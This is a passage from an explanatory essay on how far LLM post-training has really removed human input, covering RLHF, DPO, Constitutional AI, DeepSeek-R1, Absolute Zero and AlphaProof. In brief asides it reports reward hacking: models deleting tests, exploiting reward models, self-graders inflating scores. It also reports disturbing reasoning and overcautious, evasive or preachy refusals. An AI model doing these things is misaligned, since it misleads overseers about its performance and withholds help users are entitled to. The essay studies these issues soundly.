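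People can contribute to this formula by writing the answer or by making the judgments behind the coefficient $c_t$. Swapping one source for another takes a single line of algebra, and writers naturally call this replacing human feedback. But the swap doesn't show that developers have stopped using the original source. Wang and colleagues begin their section on AI feedback by saying that a language model acting as judge replaces the trained reward model. A few paragraphs later, they explain that *Constitutional AI* still trained a reward model, partly on human judgments.

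### Reasons for change, and the people left out

Cost is the most common explanation for why methods changed, and six of the nine texts mention the price of human data. Lambert's RLHF Book adds that groups building open models could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, which helps explain why they turned to text written by other models. Cost is a good reason to buy less human data, but it doesn't imply that the cheaper replacement is better. Zhou, for example, calls demonstrations from skilled people the "gold standard" but lists their expense and inconsistency as disadvantages.

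The limit of human ability is a stronger reason, because it would apply even if human data were free. It is central only to Park's lecture, in which Park argues that demonstrations limit the model and RLHF takes it past that limit. Zhou makes the related but weaker point that supervised fine-tuning alone is typically not enough for superhuman performance.

Some changes removed machinery and left the human contribution alone. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, dominated open models in 2024 by Lambert's account. It trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model, by minimising

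$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_w - m_l)\big)$$

This is the loss that InstructGPT's developers used for their reward model, with a different quantity in place of each score. $m_w$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the preferred answer is under the model in training than under its starting version. $m_l$ is the same measure for the rejected answer, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The loss still compares the two answers. Park sums up the method as "No reward model. No PPO. No RL. Just preference data." (PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT used.) Park's list of what was removed does not include people, so the most popular innovation of that year doesn't fit the removal narrative.

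Most of the texts mention some human work, usually writing demonstrations and ranking answers. Jurafsky and Martin describe it most fully, mentioning 3,000 volunteers who wrote 204,000 instructions and responses in 65 languages for the Aya dataset, and researchers who checked model-written safety examples by hand. In the same chapter they write that "we can dispense with human annotator judgments altogether" by having language models choose between answers. This introduces the last of three sources of preference data, after paid annotators and votes on websites such as Reddit, though out of context it could sound like the removal narrative. Their example is a dataset whose answers were ranked by GPT-4, a model trained with human feedback.

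The texts are much less informative about problems with answers, the kind of human input that verifiable rewards depend on. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate these rewards with a question about how much birdseed someone needs for three months (the answer is 90 cups). The question comes from GSM8K, a collection of problems written by people, but the chapter mentions only that the judging needs no human. Calvin University's slides suggest checking a model's use of tools against an expected sequence of actions, but don't mention who decides that sequence. Zhou points out that a program can generate unlimited mathematics problems. This is true of sums like the one with the answer 735, but much less true of programming tasks or legal puzzles.

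Technical sources sometimes mention the human role more openly. *Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025), which proposes training models by their collective agreement, describes verifiable rewards as limited to tasks "where verifier and human-labeled data are available". A 2026 University of Washington lecture on generating training examples with language models notes in passing that the process starts from "(often human) prompts".

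The phrase "No human in the per-rollout loop" in the Calvin slides is careful, because it leaves room for people to choose the problems, write the checking program and notice when the model cheats. A later slide warns that a model rewarded for passing tests may delete the tests. The statement that people write a constitution's principles "once" is more doubtful, because auditing and updating them is continuing work, and Zhou counts the ease of doing so as an advantage of written principles.

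Wang and colleagues use "human-supervision-free" to describe a group of methods in which a model writes answers, judges them and then judges its own judgments. But in an earlier method in that group, the model scores each answer on criteria that people chose, giving it up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.

None of the nine leaves people out completely. Even Park, whose account of the methods comes closest to the removal narrative, ends with open problems that involve people: communities disagree about what a good answer is, human evaluation remains the "gold standard" despite its cost, and people increasingly cannot tell whether an expert-level answer is correct. Park's description of removing annotators as "huge for scaling" is compatible with these problems because it concerns the cost of training, while people's inability to judge the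 results affects whether anyone can trust the outcome.

### Why teaching texts straighten history

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described this kind of simplification in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Textbooks are meant to teach students quickly what scientists now believe, so they mention earlier work mainly where it contributed to current knowledge. Abandoned problems and methods disappear, and past scientists seem to have been working on today's questions. One of Kuhn's examples is Newton, who credited Galileo with discovering that the constant force of gravity produces motion proportional to the square of the time. Galileo had found the mathematical pattern but rarely discussed forces, so Newton was crediting him with answering a question that arose only within Newton's own physics.

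Herbert Butterfield made a related argument about political history in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). He criticised historians who divided the past into friends and enemies of progress and described it as a steady advance towards the present. For example, they credited Protestant reformers with religious liberty, although many of them had no wish to tolerate their opponents, and toleration came largely out of a long conflict that neither side had planned. Butterfield thought abridgement made the problem worse, because a writer shortening a story usually cuts the complications first, which leaves an account of direct progress even if the writer never meant to argue for one.

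Butterfield's explanation, abridgement, fits post-training better than Kuhn's. Kuhn was writing about revolutions in which scientists changed their basic concepts, and the common formula shows that the change from supervised fine-tuning to RLHF was less drastic. Lecture slides are especially abridged. Park's summary of InstructGPT gives the number of prompts as the number of comparisons, and attributes the full-sized model's 85% preference rate over GPT-3 to the smallest model. Together, these errors make a small amount of human input look more powerful than it was. Zhou, with more room to explain, gets the comparisons right.

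Park's explanation of RLHF also partly resembles Newton's treatment of Galileo. Park presents RLHF as the answer to a ceiling on what demonstrations can teach, while Lambert's RLHF Book traces it to problems whose goals are hard to specify, such as what makes a good backflip. Park did not invent the motive, since Christiano and colleagues did want to train systems on tasks that people could judge but not demonstrate, but he chose the one that leads most directly to the next method.

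Abridged histories also tend to leave out wrong turns. Lambert describes a period in 2023 when many companies doubted that they needed RLHF, and the phrase "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was popular. He thinks the companies that embraced RLHF early won out. If he is right, developers who tried to skip a kind of human input fell behind, which does not fit a story of steady removal. Lambert's history has its own bias. He built several of the models he describes, and he judges past disputes partly by who succeeded, which is the habit Butterfield criticised. But he includes the disagreement, and writes of post-training's many "seasons and moods".

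Textbook authors can also include reversals in their histories when they have the space. Jurafsky and Martin's history of language processing covers seven decades in which researchers took up neural methods, abandoned them and revived them.

There are good reasons to teach the straight version. Beginners need some order, and a method is easier to remember as the solution to a problem with the previous one. A lecturer with an hour cannot cover every doubt that researchers had in 2023. Several of the methods also became popular in roughly the order of the slides, with DPO in 2023 and 2024 and verifiable rewards in 2025.

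However, a lesson can be simple without removing people step by step. Zhou starts with automatic checks because they are the easiest kind of reward to understand. Human feedback comes next, because a check cannot train a model to be "helpful, nuanced, or pleasant to talk to". This order keeps the problem-and-solution structure but makes people the solution. The choice also matters in practice, because a programmer who concludes that verifiable rewards have superseded demonstrations may start with the wrong tool. No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning the "workhorse" of post-training and often the only technique necessary. Zhou recommends it for teaching a model a company's tone of voice, which is hard to express as a reward.

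### Order of invention and order of replacement

The removal narrative presents demonstrations, comparisons, principles and checks as a single sequence, which conflates at least three: the order in which researchers invented the methods, the order in which developers apply them to one model, and the order, if any, in which developers stopped using them.

A history that began with automatic scoring would show people being added to training, and only later partly removed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward came from a game or a formula, and learning from human judgments came later. The RLHF Book traces this learning to TAMER, a 2008 system in which people scored a program's actions, and then to the human comparisons used by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. Language models followed a similar path. Wang and colleagues point out that before modern RLHF, researchers had used reinforcement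 learning to raise scores on automatic measures of text quality. By Lambert's account, the first RLHF on language models came in 2019, three years before InstructGPT made demonstrations the standard first step.

"Demonstrations, then comparisons" is really the order of steps within InstructGPT's training. Developers put demonstrations first because a model that cannot yet answer a question produces nothing worth comparing. That reason still applies after someone invents a new third or fourth step.

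Lambert and Timbers collected training recipes for eleven models or model families, from InstructGPT in 2022 to several released in 2026. All eleven include supervised fine-tuning, which is rough evidence that verifiable rewards have not replaced it. The closest to an exception is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental model trained without demonstrations and used to prepare data for the full version.

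The evidence on comparisons gives the removal narrative more support. Five of the eleven recipes mention DPO or a reward model trained on comparisons, and the summaries of the other six mention neither. But each summary is only one page long, and a stage labelled "General RL" could include preferences that the summary doesn't mention.

The test also has a limit, because supervised fine-tuning can use data other than human demonstrations. In the recipe for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, developers first train specialist models with reinforcement learning, then fine-tune a general model to imitate the specialists' written reasoning. The teaching texts say that old methods survive, and the removal narrative says that people supply less of what goes into them; both can be true. Checking whether people supply less requires knowing who or what wrote the data, which a diagram of training stages doesn't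 show.

The newest change in these recipes is about something else entirely. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, developers train several specialists, for example in mathematics and programming. A general model then writes its own answers, and at each token training reduces

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{student}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}})$$

which measures how far its predictions are from those of the relevant specialist. Lambert and Timbers explain the method's rise by the difficulty of training every skill in one run, where improving one can damage another, and by the convenience of letting separate teams work in parallel. Neither reason has to do with how much people contribute.

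Some recent methods use more detailed human feedback. *RLBFF* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, describes human feedback and verifiable rewards as having "distinct advantages" and tries to combine them. The method extracts yes-or-no judgments from people's written comments and trains a reward model to predict them. A reader's comment on the ferritin explanation might become "accurate: yes" and "easy to follow: no". Such judgments are more specific than a preference and cover far more than checking whether a number matches.

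*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) goes further, with a method for tasks that no program can easily check. Developers train against a reward model, pause so that an expert can write comments on individual answers, use the comments to update the reward model, and then resume training. Reward models trained only on the expert's numerical scores were much less robust than those that also learned from the comments. The method still aims to save the expert's time, so it shares most of the teaching texts' concern with cost. But it does so by asking the expert for fuller explanations, and it came out about a year and a half after *Tülu 3* gave verifiable rewards their name.

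## What did laboratories say they removed, and what did people still do?

Laboratories often record who wrote their training data, usually in an appendix, so readers can compare what developers said they removed with what people still did. The comparison starts with *Constitutional AI*, by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, and *DeepSeek-R1*, which are prominent examples of the removal narrative's last two steps, written principles and automatic checks. Two newer papers extend it. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to reason with "zero data". *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the same company as R1, is the training report for one of that year's leading open models.

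All four papers are largely accurate about the specific thing their developers removed. The table compares each claim with what people still supplied, with separate columns for DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero and for R1, which the company released for general use.

| | Constitutional AI | R1-Zero | Released R1 | Absolute Zero | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed removal | Human labels for harmlessness | Human-written reasoning | Most human-written reasoning | All outside training problems | Scoring models that need extensive human labelling |
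| Demonstrations | Sample critiques and revisions | None | Reasoning rewritten by annotators | One trivial program, optional | Fine-tuning data of unstated authorship |
| Comparisons | 135,296, for helpfulness | None | None described; a model judged 66,000 pairs | None | Possibly some, within a "minimal" set of annotations |
| Criteria | 16 principles for each stage | Rules for answers and format | The same, plus style and safety guidelines | Reward rules and types of task | Rubrics and rules |
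| Problems with answers | Not needed | About 80,000 | About 80,000 | None; the model wrote them | Yes, number unstated |
| Decisions | How to treat evasive answers | Which subjects to include | When to stop training on preferences | Which programs to allow | Which specialists to train |

As before, the table leaves out pretraining text.

### Constitutional AI: labels out, principles in

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain its objections. They trained it "without any human labels identifying harmful outputs", and said the only human oversight was a list of principles.

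The first stage began with a model trained only to be helpful. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it named an app for doing so. The researchers then added a standard instruction to identify anything harmful in the answer, and the model wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Next they instructed it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against the hacking. They repeated this cycle four times for each request, picking one of 16 principles at random each time. They then fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers.

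Many of the critiques were wrong or exaggerated. In one example about stealing from a grocery store, the model's fourth-round critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children. The rewritten answers were still usually less harmful than the originals. For large models, leaving out the critique made almost no difference to the harmlessness scores. The researchers kept it partly because it made the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

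In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each request, and another model chose between them. Under one principle, the judging model had to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each choice and scaled the two to add up to one. For example, if it assigned 0.42 to writing "A" and 0.18 to writing "B", these became 0.7 and 0.3, so the reward model learned a 70% preference for the first answer. The rest of the procedure was the same as in RLHF.

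The phrase "only human oversight" is true of the harmlessness labels but misleading about the whole system. The reward model learned from 182,831 model-made comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people supplied 43% of its training data. Crowdworkers had also written 42,496 of the requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a model produced the other 140,335 from examples. The model that criticised and rewrote answers could follow instructions to do so because it had already been trained on human feedback. Crowdworkers then judged the results in 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models.

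The researchers described the number of principles as "of order ten", but they used 16 for each stage, slightly more than the usual summary suggests. They chose the principles in what they called a fairly ad hoc way and recommended that a larger group of stakeholders redevelop them. They called the list a constitution partly to emphasize that developers of a general AI system always choose some principles, even if they don't state them.

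After writing the principles, the researchers still had to notice what the model did with them. With too much training, it became preachy. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it rejected the idea, then assured the user that they were "valued and worthy" exactly as they were. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, it assigned such high confidence to its choices that training on them produced more extreme answers, so the researchers limited its recorded confidence to between 40% and 60%. They chose those limits, which the constitution didn't specify, by trying several settings and keeping the one whose results looked best.

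Crowdworkers rated the finished model as less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. When Anthropic collected those labels, it asked workers only for the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasions such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, it told workers that if both answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that engaged with the request and explained the problem. The older model was therefore judged by a standard it had not been trained on, so the comparison does not show that a model labels harm better than people do. A fairer experiment would have collected new human labels under the new instructions. The result does show that a model applying written principles can compete with a large set of human labels, which was a significant finding in 2022.

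The paper partly supports the removal narrative. Bai and colleagues wrote that they had moved further from relying on human supervision, and they expected that developers could eventually do without human labels for helpfulness too. But they said they cut human input "to an extreme" to study whether the method could work, and that their longer-term goal was to make human supervision "as efficacious as possible" instead of removing it.

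They also warned, in a passage that summaries tend to omit, that using models to supervise models means "further automating (and quite possibly obscuring) decision making". They added that developers who need less human feedback may deploy systems that nobody has properly observed. But they argued that ordinary RLHF is already obscure, since no one can read tens of thousands of labels and work out what they jointly require. Both points seem right. A patient can read and dispute a principle against false reassurance, but not a collection of private comparisons. But the patient still cannot see how a model applied that principle in 180,000 cases, and the fourth critique of the grocery answer suggests that some of those applications were strange.

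### R1-Zero: grading answers against one another

In the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that reinforcement learning could improve a model's reasoning while "obviating the need for human-labeled reasoning trajectories", meaning worked solutions that people write or annotate. They suspected that such solutions could do harm by tying a model to human ways of thinking.

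To test this, they trained a base model without any demonstrations. They used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Two equally weighted rules determined the reward, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. The researchers avoided a learned reward model for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit weaknesses in such reward models during long training.

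The researchers used GRPO, in which an answer's coefficient (how strongly training encourages or discourages it) depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of a group of $G$ answers:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model tries four times to sum the multiples of 7 below 100, and each rule is worth one point. The mean reward is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71.

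| Attempt | Correct answer | Correct format | Reward | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 735, with tags | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 735, without tags | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 728, with tags | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 728, without tags | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

A correct but untidy answer earns the same reward as a tidy wrong one here because of the decision to weight the two rules equally. A developer who cared less about format could give it less weight. If all four attempts earned the same reward, none would differ from the mean, and the model would learn nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model can solve some of the time.

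In each of 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Grading them at one minute each would take a person roughly 44 working years. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, accuracy reached 86.7%.

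The claim holds for R1-Zero, since nobody showed the model how to reason during post-training, though it may already have learned to do so from human writing during pretraining. But people still had to assemble the training set, which included 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them computer-generated. The researchers also collected bugs from real software projects, each with tests that a correct repair must pass. They left out mathematical proofs because correctness was too hard to determine, so what the model practised depended partly on what could be checked.

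DeepSeek's conclusion is more exact than the slogan about human labels. The researchers wrote that the key was "the provision of hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier", and enough computing power, rather than large-scale annotation. Problems with answers replaced demonstrations. This can be a very good trade, because a teacher's worked solution gives the model one text to imitate, while developers can use a teacher's problem and answer to grade any number of attempts.

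### What did DeepSeek put back for the released R1?

R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English, was hard to read and did poorly at general tasks such as writing. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) reconstruct how eight research ideas developed, including the one behind R1-Zero. By their account, DeepSeek began with reinforcement learning on a model that had already learned from demonstrations, then tried reinforcement learning alone, and finally brought back starting examples as part of a longer procedure. The last step runs against the removal narrative, because DeepSeek restored some of an input it had successfully removed.

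The researchers also abandoned an attempt to reward individual steps of reasoning. They found that steps were hard to define, automatic labels could be unsatisfactory, and labelling by hand would have been too much work to scale up.

To make the starting examples, the researchers collected thousands of problems, had R1-Zero attempt them and kept the correct, readable attempts. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then imitated their versions to rewrite more examples, and people checked its output. The researchers said their reasons were mainly "product-driven", because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. They added that this style might lead users to trust the model too much, and that it reflected DeepSeek's design choices rather than human-like intelligence.

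These examples partly conflict with the paper's claim. R1-Zero had already solved the problems, but the annotators edited the reasoning for a model to imitate. R1-Zero learned to reason without human-written demonstrations, and people then helped teach R1 how to phrase its reasoning.

DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on the starting examples, then again trained it with automatic checks. This time it added a reward for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, the reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. The researchers kept it because people preferred the more readable output, although correctness alone would have been a reason to drop it.

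The next stage used 804,745 supervised samples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems. The model had produced several answers to each, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, and DeepSeek took some of them from the training data for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. For some of these tasks, DeepSeek-V3 wrote out its thinking before answering, and annotators "meticulously" verified the accuracy of the outputs. The appendix gives the number of samples but not the number of annotators or the hours they worked. The author list credits two researchers with jointly leading data labelling for the whole project.

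Reinforcement learning came last, with two reward models added for general requests. For helpfulness, DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order so that neither benefited from its position. The researchers kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. For safety, they used 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines, but the paper does not say whether people or a model applied the labels.

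The researchers used these preference rewards in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. In an earlier run, the reward had kept rising while performance at competitive programming fell, because the model was learning to raise its score without giving better answers. Choosing when to stop was therefore one of the human contributions to R1, and it required a measure other than the reward.

The paper reports test results after each stage. The middle column below is for a model fine-tuned only on the starting examples.

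| Test | R1-Zero | Starting examples only | Released R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |

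Opponents of the removal narrative could cite the first three rows, where the model with more human input did much better. Supporters could cite the last two, where that model scored 4.3 points lower in science and 9.3 points lower in the Chinese mathematics competition, as one might expect if human habits get in the way of good reasoning.

The table gives only limited support to either side, because R1 is not R1-Zero with some human examples added. The researchers returned to the base model for both rounds of fine-tuning, so the model in the middle column had had no reinforcement learning. It scored 59.0 on the AIME, well below R1-Zero's final score but far above the 15.6 at which R1-Zero started training. A few thousand examples produced most of that gain, though the reasoning in them came largely from R1-Zero. The released model then went through several more changes, and the table does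 not separate their effects.

The gains also came at different stages. About two-thirds of the improvement in following instructions was already present after training on the starting examples, which people had helped to write. On AlpacaEval, the largest rise, from 62.1 to 87.6, came in the last stage, when a model supplied the preferences. GPT-4 judges the answers in that test, so part of the gain may reflect what model judges tend to score highly. To judge the 66,000 pairs, DeepSeek had used a format borrowed from Arena-Hard, another test with a model as judge. R1's score on Arena-Hard rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the same stage. But people liked the result too. A week after its release, R1 shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous models.

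DeepSeek's researchers called both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning indispensable. They said they used human annotation for tasks with no reliable reward, though they hoped a more robust reward model would eventually help with those tasks.

### How much data is "zero data"?

R1-Zero still needed a collection of problems. Zhao and colleagues removed that requirement too. They worried that people could not keep writing enough good problems, and that a model more intelligent than people might learn little from human-written ones. In their system, a single model invents programming tasks and solves them. They present this as a route to self-improvement "entirely without human intervention".

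Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The seven-times-table sum can serve as an illustration. The program adds the positive multiples of 7 below a given number, the input is 100, and the output is 735. Hiding one part at a time gives three kinds of exercise:

- The model sees the program and the input 100, and predicts 735.
- It sees the program and the output 735, and looks for an input that would produce it. Any whole number from 99 to 105 works, so the system runs the program on the model's suggestion and does not insist on 100.
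- It sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. The system tests the result on further inputs that the model has not seen.

Nobody has to write the answers, because an ordinary Python interpreter computes them. The model also earns a reward for inventing useful tasks. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of its own attempts at a task that succeed, the reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

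With four attempts, a task scores 0.75 if the model solves it once, 0.25 if it solves it three times, and 0 if it always or never solves it. This scoring automatically handles the requirement in DeepSeek's method that problems be neither too easy nor too hard.

Training used no outside problems, answers or worked solutions, so "zero data" is a fair description of the post-training examples. The researchers supplied one example, a program that returns its input, and believe the system could have started without it. "Without human intervention" is much harder to defend. The researchers chose the three kinds of exercise, wrote the instructions for inventing and solving them, and set the penalties for wrong answers and bad formatting. They banned programs that used certain software packages, which might damage the system running them, and programs with random results, which are difficult to check.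 They also started with Qwen and Llama models, which other companies had pretrained on very large collections of text and code.

Even so, the results are impressive. The best-known version, with seven billion parameters, averaged 50.4 across tests of programming and mathematics, against 48.6 for the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated examples. The models compared did not all start from the same base model, but two others that started from the same programming model and trained on 22,000 curated problems averaged only 42.4 and 44.3, so a better starting point doesn't fully explain the advantage.

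Curated data did better in other comparisons. In mathematics alone, the self-taught model scored 39.1, while three models trained on curated mathematics problems scored between 41.6 and 45.8. The method also raised a Llama model's average from 16.0 to 19.2, but training on curated mathematics problems raised it to 20.5. Invented tasks can evidently replace human problems in some cases, but whether they are the better choice depends on the subject and the model. The gains were also larger for larger Qwen programming models, which suggests that the method depends heavily on the model's existing abilities.

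The Llama version also sometimes produced disturbing reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues called an "uh-oh moment" and cited as a reason for future work on safety. The reward did not discourage such reasoning, because the interpreter checks only whether the output is right, so the researchers had to notice it themselves.

### DeepSeek-V4 and the "minimal set" of annotations

By 2026 the interesting claims were about tasks that no program can check. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, for these tasks, the company's researchers dropped the conventional reward models of RLHF, which need "extensive human annotation". They used rubrics instead and had the model being trained grade the answers.

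For the ferritin question, the model would write an explanation and also judge it, reasoning about whether it met a list of criteria. DeepSeek trained both skills together, on the theory that better reasoning would also improve the model's judging. The researchers report strong results with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

People still supplied some annotations, though the description of the method gives no figure for "minimal." Even a few annotations matter because training a judge requires some standard for a good judgment. Without one, a model that grades itself could learn to give high scores regardless of quality. Human annotations presumably provide that standard, although the report does not explain how. People may also have written the rubrics. The researchers say they used rubrics to guide data curation, but not how much of the drafting they gave to a model.

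Comparing the newer method with RLHF also makes the change look larger than it was for DeepSeek. The company had already used a model to judge the 66,000 helpfulness pairs for R1, so that part of its training did not depend on extensive human comparisons. Compared with R1, the newer method mainly removed the separate model that turned preferences into a single score.

DeepSeek also used familiar methods, training specialist models that each began with fine-tuning and then combining them through distillation. The researchers set different length limits and penalties for three levels of reasoning effort, and wrote an instruction for the highest level telling the model to use "absolute maximum" effort and take no shortcuts. These were all decisions about how the model should behave, though none would appear in a count of labelled examples.

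Reliance on existing text seems to have increased. DeepSeek pretrained V3, the basis of R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the larger version of V4 on 33 trillion. The researchers filtered mass-produced, automatically generated text out of the web pages, because training on too much of it can make models worse, and gave priority to long documents such as scientific papers. Meanwhile, they were cutting back on human annotation in post-training.

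### Does inherited human input count?

A developer can report that no person compared any answers and still use a judge model trained on human comparisons. Anthropic's model could criticise its own answers because crowdworkers had taught it to be helpful. DeepSeek-V3 had been through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before it judged answers for R1. Its pretraining data, which the company describes as ordinary web pages and e-books, also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1 may therefore have benefited indirectly from people OpenAI had paid, without DeepSeek intending it.

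There is a reasonable case for leaving inherited human contributions out of the count. Reuse makes these methods cheaper, since a company that trains ten models with one old set of labels needs less new work for each. If every inherited contribution counted in full, no language model could ever reduce its dependence on people, because all of them learn from human writing, and the measure would be useless for comparing methods. For questions about cost, new human input is the right thing to count.

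Inherited input works less well as a guide to what a model should do now, because old judgments reflect the standards of the people who made them. Anthropic's labels still rewarded evasive answers after its researchers had decided they wanted explanations. Similarly, in the blood test example, if doctors changed their advice about treating low ferritin, a judge trained on old comparisons could keep scoring explanations that gave the old advice higher, however many new answers it graded. Someone would have to notice the problem and supply a new criterion or new examples.

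## Is human data a ceiling on what models can do?

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that human examples and judgments limit what AI systems can achieve, and that systems can pass this limit by learning mainly from the consequences of their own actions. This is the best argument for the removal narrative because, if it is right, developers should want to use less human data even where it is cheap and plentiful.

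### Why learn from experience?

Silver and Sutton write that in mathematics, programming and science, developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. The research group Epoch AI expects developers to use up the stock of public human text, around 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032 (cited in The Next Web, 2026). DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, equal to about a ninth of that stock.

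A shortage of human text would matter less if models could write a good substitute. Silver and Sutton argue, however, that a model that keeps improving will quickly outgrow any fixed method of generating data. Data from an agent's own experience can keep pace with its ability, because a stronger agent gets into harder situations. AlphaZero, for instance, played against itself, so its opponent was always as strong as it was.

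Silver and Sutton also argue that copying people can reproduce many human abilities, but that existing data cannot contain a theorem nobody has thought of. They imagine a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem by the actions of spirits. One trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making predictions and testing them against the world, which a system that only imitates text cannot do.

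The last argument is that human judges limit what a model can discover. In RLHF, a person usually decides whether an answer is good before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement" and say it usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling", because a system cannot discover a better strategy if the raters don't appreciate it. They would replace it with *grounded rewards*, signals from the environment that measure an action's effects.

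A grounded reward can still come from a person. In their example, someone who has eaten a cake reports whether it was tasty, rather than an expert scoring the recipe in advance. For the ferritin question, a rater who picks the clearer of two explanations is judging them before seeing their effect on a patient. A grounded signal might be whether the patient could still explain the result a week later, or had booked the follow-up test.

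Silver and Sutton's essay is less hostile to human input than the removal narrative. They concede in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. They also credit training on human text with giving AI systems a breadth that their own field had not achieved. Agents like AlphaZero never moved from simulations with a precise reward to the open-ended problems of real life. But they think the field lost, in exchange, a system's ability to discover things for itself.

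### Three possible ceilings

Writers use "ceiling" for at least three different limits, and evidence about one may say little about the others.

The *imitation ceiling* applies to a system that only copies people. It can be higher than any one person's performance, because the system usually copies many people at once. Suppose three doctors each interpret 80% of blood tests correctly and make their mistakes independently. A model that learned to give the majority's interpretation would be right about 90% of the time, more often than any of the doctors. But it would still misread any test that most of them misread.

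The *judging ceiling* applies to a system trained to win human approval. It is usually higher still, because people can recognise things they cannot do themselves, such as a good backflip by a simulated robot. It also depends on when people judge. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, expert commentators at first suspected that its 37th move was a mistake. A rater scoring moves one at a time might have taught the program not to play it, but under the rules of Go only the result of the game counted, and AlphaGo won.

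The *starting-point ceiling* would apply to any system that began with human text, whatever training came afterwards. If it existed, developers would eventually have to give up pretraining as well. Silver and Sutton don't argue for this ceiling, and their main examples of progress, AlphaProof and DeepSeek's R1 work, both started from human data. But readers can easily infer it from phrases such as "the era of human data", and the most sweeping version of the removal narrative depends on it.

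### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the essay, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with the proof checker.

The technical paper, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), describes more human input than this. The researchers first pretrained a network of three billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. Next, before any reinforcement learning, they trained it to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of proofs that people wrote in Lean.

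In this final phase, the network proposes a step, Lean carries it out or rejects it, and a search like AlphaZero's explores the most promising continuations. Each step subtracts one point from the score, so the system learns to find shorter proofs. When a step splits a problem into parts, the score depends only on the longest part. A split into parts that need three and five more steps scores −5, while a split into two parts that need four more steps each scores −4, though both need eight steps in total. The rule rewards dividing a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

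Go always starts from an empty board, but mathematics has no single starting position from which a program can reach every problem, so the researchers needed a huge supply of problems. People had written very few in Lean. The researchers took about a million problems in ordinary language and used a model based on Google's Gemini to turn them into about 80 million formal ones. The translations didn't have to be faithful. If the sum in our running example was mistranslated to say that the multiples of 7 below 100 add up to 753, AlphaProof could still learn by disproving it.

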